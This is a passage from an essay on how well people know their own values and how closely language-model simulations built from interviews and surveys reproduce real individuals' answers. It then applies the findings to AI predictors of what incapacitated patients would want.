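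Nisbett and Wilson could explain why people were accurate about homes, since size and traffic are obvious and plausible reasons for choosing one. Their theory less easily explains why observers were less accurate. The observers could see the same features and had the same general ideas about what people want in a home, so they should have been just as accurate if people knew their own weights only from such ideas.

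A person's confidence in a particular answer seems to be more informative than her general opinion of herself. In both experiments by Strandberg and colleagues, people were more confident of the answers they corrected than of those they left uncorrected (70 points to 56 in the first experiment, 77 to 58 in the second). The solicitor could reasonably ask Ines how sure she is of each choice and rely more on the ones she is sure of.

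### Interpreting oneself and making up one's mind

Philosophers disagree about what someone is doing when she says what she values. Peter Carruthers argues that we know our own attitudes much as we know other people's, by interpreting behaviour. On his view, Ines infers what she wants from hearing herself speak warmly of the hospice and noticing that she feels guilty about the charity, and she can get it wrong, as the solicitor can.

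If Carruthers is right, we would expect choice blindness, because people who see their own rating beside a statement would treat it as evidence of what they think. The results from observers in the study of homes do not decisively refute him. He can say that people interpret their own feelings, mental images and inner speech as well as their outward behaviour, and the observers had no access to these inner experiences.

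Richard Moran thinks this leaves out something important. If someone asks you whether there will be a war, you think about armies and governments rather than searching your mind for a belief, and your conclusion is your belief. In the same way, Ines can answer a question about what she wants for the hospice by thinking about the hospice. On Moran's view, she has special authority over the answer because she is making up her mind, which nobody else can do for her.

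Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett explain why choice blindness is awkward for this view. Moran ties knowing one's attitude to having reasons for it, but people in these experiments readily offered reasons for answers they had never given. Moran could accept the "choice change" reading and say they made up their minds afresh as they spoke. But their reasons seem to have come from a false belief about what they had already chosen, so they were hardly considering the question with an open mind.

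The two views give the solicitor different grounds for listening to Ines. If Carruthers is right, her account is evidence about her values, usually better informed than a stranger's, and he should weigh it against her choices. If Moran is right, her answer may also be a decision, which could have authority over her will even if it describes her past choices badly. That authority would help with delegated faithfulness only while she can still decide.

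### Testing reports about deep values

People can know how much weight they give to different considerations when they choose, and still not endorse those weights. A man who smokes every day but wishes he didn't might accurately report that craving outweighs health when he buys cigarettes. Morris and colleagues tested how well people know what drives their choices, but people may not know equally well what they would endorse on reflection.

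Some evidence also suggests that people's explanations are less reliable for important matters than for homes. In an experiment that Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett describe, Timothy Wilson and Dolores Kraft asked people who were dating to list reasons why their relationship was going well or badly, and the participants' view of the relationship shifted afterwards. In related work, people who hadn't listed reasons predicted more accurately how their relationships would go than people who had.

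To compare how well people know their deep values with how well they know what they value in a home, researchers could ask people to divide real money between causes that differ in closeness, need and the number of lives at stake. Each person would first state how much each of these factors should matter to her, then make about a hundred decisions over several months, and finally state how much each factor had mattered. She would make the decisions in private, because Morris and colleagues warn that people may hide their social biases or prefer not to know about them.

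The researchers could then make four checks:

- *Prediction.* They would fit a model to half of the decisions and see whether adding the person's stated weights helped it to predict the other half. If a model predicted 70% of the new decisions without her account and 75% with it, her account would have corrected the model. If the figure stayed at 70%, the model would have had nothing to learn from it.
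- *Observers.* Her partner and a stranger would see the same decisions and estimate her weights. She should beat both if she has knowledge that others lack.
- *Hidden influences.* The order of the causes would vary at random, and the researchers would ask her whether it had affected her.
- *Altered reports.* Some people would see their stated weights with two of them swapped. The researchers would record whether they noticed, and whether their later decisions followed the original weights or the altered ones.

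People's reports about their deep values would be as good as their reports about homes if their stated weights matched the fitted ones about as closely and they beat the observers by a similar margin. The reports would be better than the survey answers if people usually noticed the swap. People might still know their values without knowing that the order of the causes had affected them.

Even good results would not fully apply to Ines, who will never see her decision carried out. But the solicitor could try the first check on a small scale while she is well. He could ask her how much family, need and years of life matter to her, then give her twenty invented bequests to choose between. If her stated weights predicted most of those choices, he would have some reason to believe her when she said his model was wrong.

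## How AI simulations of real people compare with the people

The solicitor's twenty invented bequests would test how well Ines's account of herself predicts her choices. Researchers have run much larger tests with language models. They give a model a person's completed interview or questionnaire, have it answer further questions as that person, and compare its answers with the person's own. In some studies the person answers the same questions twice. The researchers can then see how consistent the person is, how consistent the model is, and where the two disagree.

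### A thousand people, asked twice

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, and revised the study with a newer model in November 2026. An AI interviewer first talked with each person for about two hours about their life, work and opinions. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. They completed a personality questionnaire, played five games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

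The researchers gave the newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, varying amounts of information about each person, but never the answer it was predicting. They dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview, which left 150.

| What the prediction used | Matched the person's answer |
|---|---|
| A random guess | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| A short paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
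| Demographic facts, such as age and party | 60.4% |
| The person's answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic facts barely improved on giving the most common answer every time, which would have scored 59.3%. With both the interview and the survey, the model closed two-thirds of the gap between that score and people's agreement with their own answers on a retest. When the researchers removed a random 80% of each transcript, the interview simulation lost only 2.3 points. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered its score by less than one point, so most of the gain came from what people said rather than how they said it.

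Retest agreement is a sensible benchmark, but a model can exceed it. When Ines answered from her ten considerations, she gave the same answer twice 54% of the time, but a model that always gave her more common answer would match her answer 65% of the time.

The simulations did much worse on the games. Each predicted people's choices about as well as assuming that everyone made the average choice. Within each game, the amounts that the best-informed simulation gave or kept correlated with the real amounts at only 0.11 on average, while people's own choices two weeks apart correlated at 0.44. People were fairly consistent in how generous they were, but their two-hour interviews, which could contain only what they knew about themselves and chose to tell, revealed little about their generosity.

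Three of the researchers have since co-founded a company that develops such simulations.

### Too orderly and too repetitive

Park and colleagues also compared the simulated sample with the real one. The correlations here are absolute values, so they measure how strongly two answers are linked, whether positively or negatively.

| | Demographic facts only | Interview and survey | The people |
|---|---|---|---|
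| Average correlation between two attitudes | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Share of all variation that lies along one dimension | 43% | 24% | 14% |
| Average correlation between an attitude and political ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Spread of answers (people = 1) | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |

A simulated person's view on one issue predicts their other views far better than a real person's does. In Converse's terms, the simulations have too much constraint. They mostly lack combinations of views that are unusual but coherent, so the extra constraint doesn't mean they contain fewer contradictions.

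The simulations also gave more consistent answers than the people did. When the researchers ran the best-informed simulation twice for 200 of the participants, it gave the same survey answer 95% of the time, compared with 80% for the same people asked two weeks apart. On the personality questions the figures were 91% and 58%, and in the games 87% and 53%. The comparison is a little unfair to the people, because they had two weeks of new experience between their answers, while the model received identical information both times.

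How often a simulation repeats its answers also depends on the model. When simulating 100 people, GPT-4o, the older OpenAI model in the first version of the study, gave the same answer twice 79% of the time, compared with 81% for the people themselves. Yet when it was given only the interview, the correlations between its attitudes were 2.27 times as strong as people's, compared with 2.01 times for Claude. A simulation can therefore change its answers about as often as a real person does and still have opinions that are too closely linked.

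### Loosening the links without losing stability

If simulated opinions are too closely correlated, an obvious remedy is to make the answers more random. Bang, Kim and Min (November 2026) tested this in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, using three American surveys and three language models. When they gave a model only a demographic and political profile, the simulated opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as people's. Party loyalty explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated opinions as in people's.

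They then tried several common remedies, such as raising the model's temperature, telling it to avoid party stereotypes, and adding an invented life story. On Qwen, one of the three models, these remedies loosened the links but left the simulated people with only 33% to 59% of the retest reliability that real people showed over ten days. The simulated people switched sides on an issue 14.9% to 18.1% of the time, compared with 8.1% for real people. When the researchers forced the answers to be steady again, the links tightened.

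A small calculation shows why randomness is the wrong remedy. Suppose each answer is the sum of a party line that applies to every issue, a lasting personal deviation on that issue, and a chance error. If the three parts are unrelated, the correlation between two issues is the party line's share of the total variance. The retest correlation is the combined share of the party line and the lasting deviation.

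| Simulated public | Party line | Lasting deviation | Chance error | Correlation between issues | Retest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the party | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Follows the party, with more randomness | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Has lasting views of its own | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Real people resemble the last row, since their attitudes are loosely linked but fairly stable. Bang and colleagues therefore gave each simulated person lasting peculiarities. They randomly drew how closely the person follows politics, how much they care about six broad values, and how they differ from their own side on each issue, then wrote these traits into the profile. A simulated Democrat's profile might, for example, describe his views on taxes as "noticeably more conservative than most people who share your general politics". Simulated people who follow politics closely did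 not deviate from their side, while those who rarely follow it deviated on about four issues in five.

That pattern comes from Converse, who thought constraint was strongest among the politically engaged. He treated the others as people without opinions, but the researchers treated them as having odd but stable ones. Their own data gave this some support, because weaker partisans were no less reliable on retest than strong ones.

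The researchers also made each simulated person favour their most likely answers more strongly, and adjusted the totals to match real survey results for each party. With these changes, the simulated people on Qwen reached 95% of human reliability and changed sides 7.4% of the time. The researchers also measured how much the simulations' full table of correlations differed from the human one. The difference was 1.68 for the new simulations and at least 2.24 for the older kinds once they were about equally steady, compared with 1.10 between two samples of real people. Removing the deviations on particular issues raised the difference from 1.68 to 1.85 on Qwen, and from 1.84 to 2.36 on a second model, Gemma.

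Even the improved simulated public differs more from real people than two samples of real people differ from each other. GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced of the three models, applied each deviation to every question on a topic, which made opinions within the topic too uniform. In one of two comparisons on that model, a plain instruction to avoid stereotypes worked better. On Gemma, the simulated people became steadier than real ones.

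The simulations were also too easily swayed. In a real experiment, news stories about topics such as crime shifted people's support for related spending by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, while the improved simulations shifted by 0.31 to 0.48. Park and colleagues found the same weakness in their five experiments, where even the best-informed simulation exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 4.9. This is partly because simulated people differ too little from one another, so a change of wording moves them all together. Simulations with closely linked opinions are evidently still subject to the framing effects that make real people's answers look inconsistent.

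The main limitation for modelling one person is that the deviations are random. A simulated Ines might have a lasting preference for the hospice that the real Ines never had. A thousand such simulations could together resemble the public well without any one of them resembling a real member of it.

### Answers that fit the profile

*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès), another study from November 2026, measured this gap between profile and person. It used 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Two small models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, received 31 of each person's survey answers, covering their country, nine facts about their circumstances and 21 ratings of what mattered to them. The models then answered 15 attitude questions as that person.

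| | People | Gemini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance the profile explains, as a share of the variance among people | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Correlation with the estimated average answer for the profile | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with the actual person | | 0.28 | 0.26 |

The profile explained less than a fifth of the variation in real answers, but it produced two to three times as much variation in the simulated ones. The simulated answers were closer to the typical answer for a profile than real people's answers were, and only weakly related to the particular person's answers. Repeating the simulation didn't recover the person's own answers, and GPT-5-mini's answers varied between runs only 12% as much as the part of people's answers that the profile left unexplained.

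The models seem to have relied heavily on whichever professed value sounded most like the question. When GPT-5-mini answered a question about reducing income differences, the person's rating of equal treatment and opportunity accounted for 67% of what the profile explained. In real people's answers, that rating accounted for 14%, and their country mattered most. On personal responsibility for climate change, the rating for caring about nature accounted for 62% in the model's answers and 25% in people's.

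Many people sincerely value equal treatment and still oppose redistribution, perhaps because they think taxes are already high enough or don't trust the government to spend the money well. The models subtly simplified people by treating the value as if it nearly determined their view of the policy. A model that does this, told that Ines thinks every life counts the same, would probably predict that she would choose the charity, whatever she had decided about a mother's duties.

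The models also underestimated indifference to politics. One in five real respondents was "not at all interested" in politics, but the models gave that answer for only one profile in a thousand. Newer and larger models may do better, and Park and colleagues had better results with much fuller information. But better predictions were possible even with the same 31 facts. The researchers' estimate of the average answer for each profile correlated at 0.44 with real individuals' answers, well above the correlation for either model. That estimate used real answers to the same questions, which the models had not seen, so it shows how accurate predictions from those facts could be rather than how accurate the models should have been.

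### New questions and new facts

More information about a person doesn't always make a simulation of them more accurate. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built a "digital twin" of each of 1,784 Americans from their answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. They then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. Accuracy is one minus the gap between the person's answer and the twin's, divided by the range of the scale. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833.

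| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The twins were 75% accurate, compared with 73% for a model with no information about the person. Giving the model a person's full set of answers did not make it significantly more accurate than giving it 14 demographic facts, although it did help the model tell which people would answer higher or lower than others. Peng and colleagues list five ways the twins distorted people: they differed too little from one another, followed stereotypes, represented some groups better than others, had ideological leanings of their own, and were too rational.

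These results look worse than those of Park and colleagues, but the tasks were different. Most General Social Survey questions are about attitudes and circumstances close to what people had already described. The twins had to respond to new situations. So did the simulations in the money games, and the interviews didn't help there either. The studies also used different models and measures, so we can't say how much of the gap comes from the task.

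*HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested new situations more directly, though with only 54 people. A chatbot interviewed each person about health care, surveillance or housing rules. Models then had to infer the person's current views and predict how those views would change if the facts were different. For example, a model might have to predict how someone would feel about surveillance cameras if the authorities kept the footage for only two days and looked at it only after something had gone wrong.

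When people were asked about their current views again after two weeks, they gave the same answer 85% of the time. The best models were 7 to 9 points less accurate. The gap was wider for changes of view, where GPT-4o scored 63% and people scored 86% when retested. Giving the models more of the interview hardly improved their predictions of these changes. The human figures are rough because they come from only 13 people.

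The researchers also gave GPT-4o a person's interview on one topic and asked it to predict their views on another. Its accuracy on current views fell from 75% to 59%, and on changes of view from 63% to 45%. They conclude that models match associations within a topic instead of following how the individual reasons. That may be true, but accuracy could also have fallen because people's views on one topic, such as cameras, reveal little about their views on another, such as housing, which would limit any model. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could ask participants' friends to make the same predictions from the same interviews.

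### Does consistency cause the misses?

Simulations are more consistent than people, and they often get people wrong. There is only weak evidence that the excess consistency causes the errors.

A model that always gave Ines's more common answer would match her 65% of the time. If it imitated her wavering by giving that answer at random 65% of the time, it would match her only 54% of the time. A model asked for one best guess will give steadier answers than the person does, which increases its predictive faithfulness but somewhat reduces its descriptive faithfulness.

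Part of the excess linking has a similar source. Chance errors in people's answers weaken the correlations between them, as Spearman showed, and a best guess leaves those errors out. When Park and colleagues corrected for this in both people's answers and the simulation's, the links in Claude's interview simulation fell from 2.01 to 1.43 times as strong as people's. They also trained a standard statistical method, with no language model, to predict each survey answer from a person's other answers. Its predictions were linked 1.45 times as strongly as people's answers, and it was right 72.6% of the time, almost exactly as often as the best-informed simulation.

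The simulations' accuracy depended mainly on how much information they had about the person. Among the simulations that used Claude, those with the loosest links between attitudes were also the least accurate, which is evidence against tight links causing the misses. These simulations were built from people's short paragraphs about themselves and had an average correlation of 0.18. The researchers also trained a smaller model on other participants' answers. Given only demographic facts, it linked attitudes as tightly as Claude did with the interview and survey, at 0.21, but it matched people's answers 62.2% of the time, compared with 72.8% for Claude. When the smaller model also received the interview and survey, it matched 75.2%.

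Stereotyping could also explain the excess consistency, though this explanation overlaps with thin information. The simulations built from short paragraphs agreed with a purely demographic prediction 75% of the time and with the actual person 60% of the time. Those built from the interview and survey agreed with the demographic prediction 69% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. A model that has little information about someone has to fill the gaps with information about the group, which makes its answers both stereotyped and too tightly linked. The same lack of information would then cause both the excess consistency and the wrong answers.

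Too much consistency may still explain some of the simulations' errors. Simulations based on interviews were least accurate for political moderates, whose views we would expect a model to misjudge if it assumed that people's opinions on different issues line up. But moderates were also among the people whose own answers changed most over two weeks, so they would be hard for any model to predict. The models in the European study, which gave too much weight to professed values, were less accurate than they could have been with the information they had. A cleaner test would give two versions of a model the same information about each person, use instructions or training that revealed nothing about the answers to weaken the links one version assumes between a person's views, and see which version matched the individuals more often.

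### Patients who cannot speak

These findings matter most when someone would act on a simulation's answer. Doctors often have to treat patients who can no longer say what they want. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that most people leave no written instructions, and that the instructions people do leave often don't cover the situation that arises.

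In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor*. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, researchers would survey many people about their background, health, values and experiences, and which treatments they would want in imagined situations. A statistical model would then estimate what a patient with similar characteristics would probably choose.

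Suppose 70% of patients like Ines would refuse a ventilator. A model that always predicted refusal would be right for 70% of them, which may be as accurate as many relatives are. But its errors would all fall on the 30% who differ from most patients with their profile. One of those patients might reasonably object that the model ignored how she differed from the rest.

To meet this kind of objection, Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised predictor (the P4) that would learn from the patient's own writings. Critics are still not persuaded, and *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues for a different AI tool. Earp and colleagues reviewed every published criticism they knew of and replied that the concerns don't show that nobody should develop a P4.

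In the simulation studies, personal data helped most when they concerned the matter in question. Years of emails about work and holidays might therefore do little to help a model predict whether a patient would want a ventilator. A long conversation about illness, recorded while she was well, would probably be more useful. Even a model with information about her values might not weigh them as she did. Suppose a woman often said that she valued her independence above everything, but accepted every treatment her doctors offered. A model that behaved like GPT-5-mini in the European study might predict that she would refuse the ventilator, because refusing fits what she said. Her daughter would remember the treatments and might predict that she would accept it.

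People also change their minds as they become ill. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care in ways that were hard to foresee. A model built from a patient's earlier records might correctly predict what she wanted for her future self when she was healthy, but miss what she would want once she was ill. Relatives have the same difficulty, and according to the article, research has not yet shown whether AI predicts patients' preferences better or worse than they do.

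A predictor could report a probability to the family, since giving the same confident answer every time would hide all this from them. When Park and colleagues asked their simulations of 200 of the participants how likely each survey answer was, the probabilities matched how often people gave those answers. This accuracy may not carry over from survey questions to decisions about ventilators, but researchers could check by asking patients who can still speak.

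If a well-tested predictor estimated a 95% chance of refusal, the daughter would have a strong reason to refuse on her mother's behalf. At 55%, she would know mainly that her mother might have accepted or refused, so the rule that she should choose what her mother would have chosen would give her little guidance. She could instead use the other standard for surrogates, which is to choose whatever is best for the patient overall, but she would have to judge that herself.
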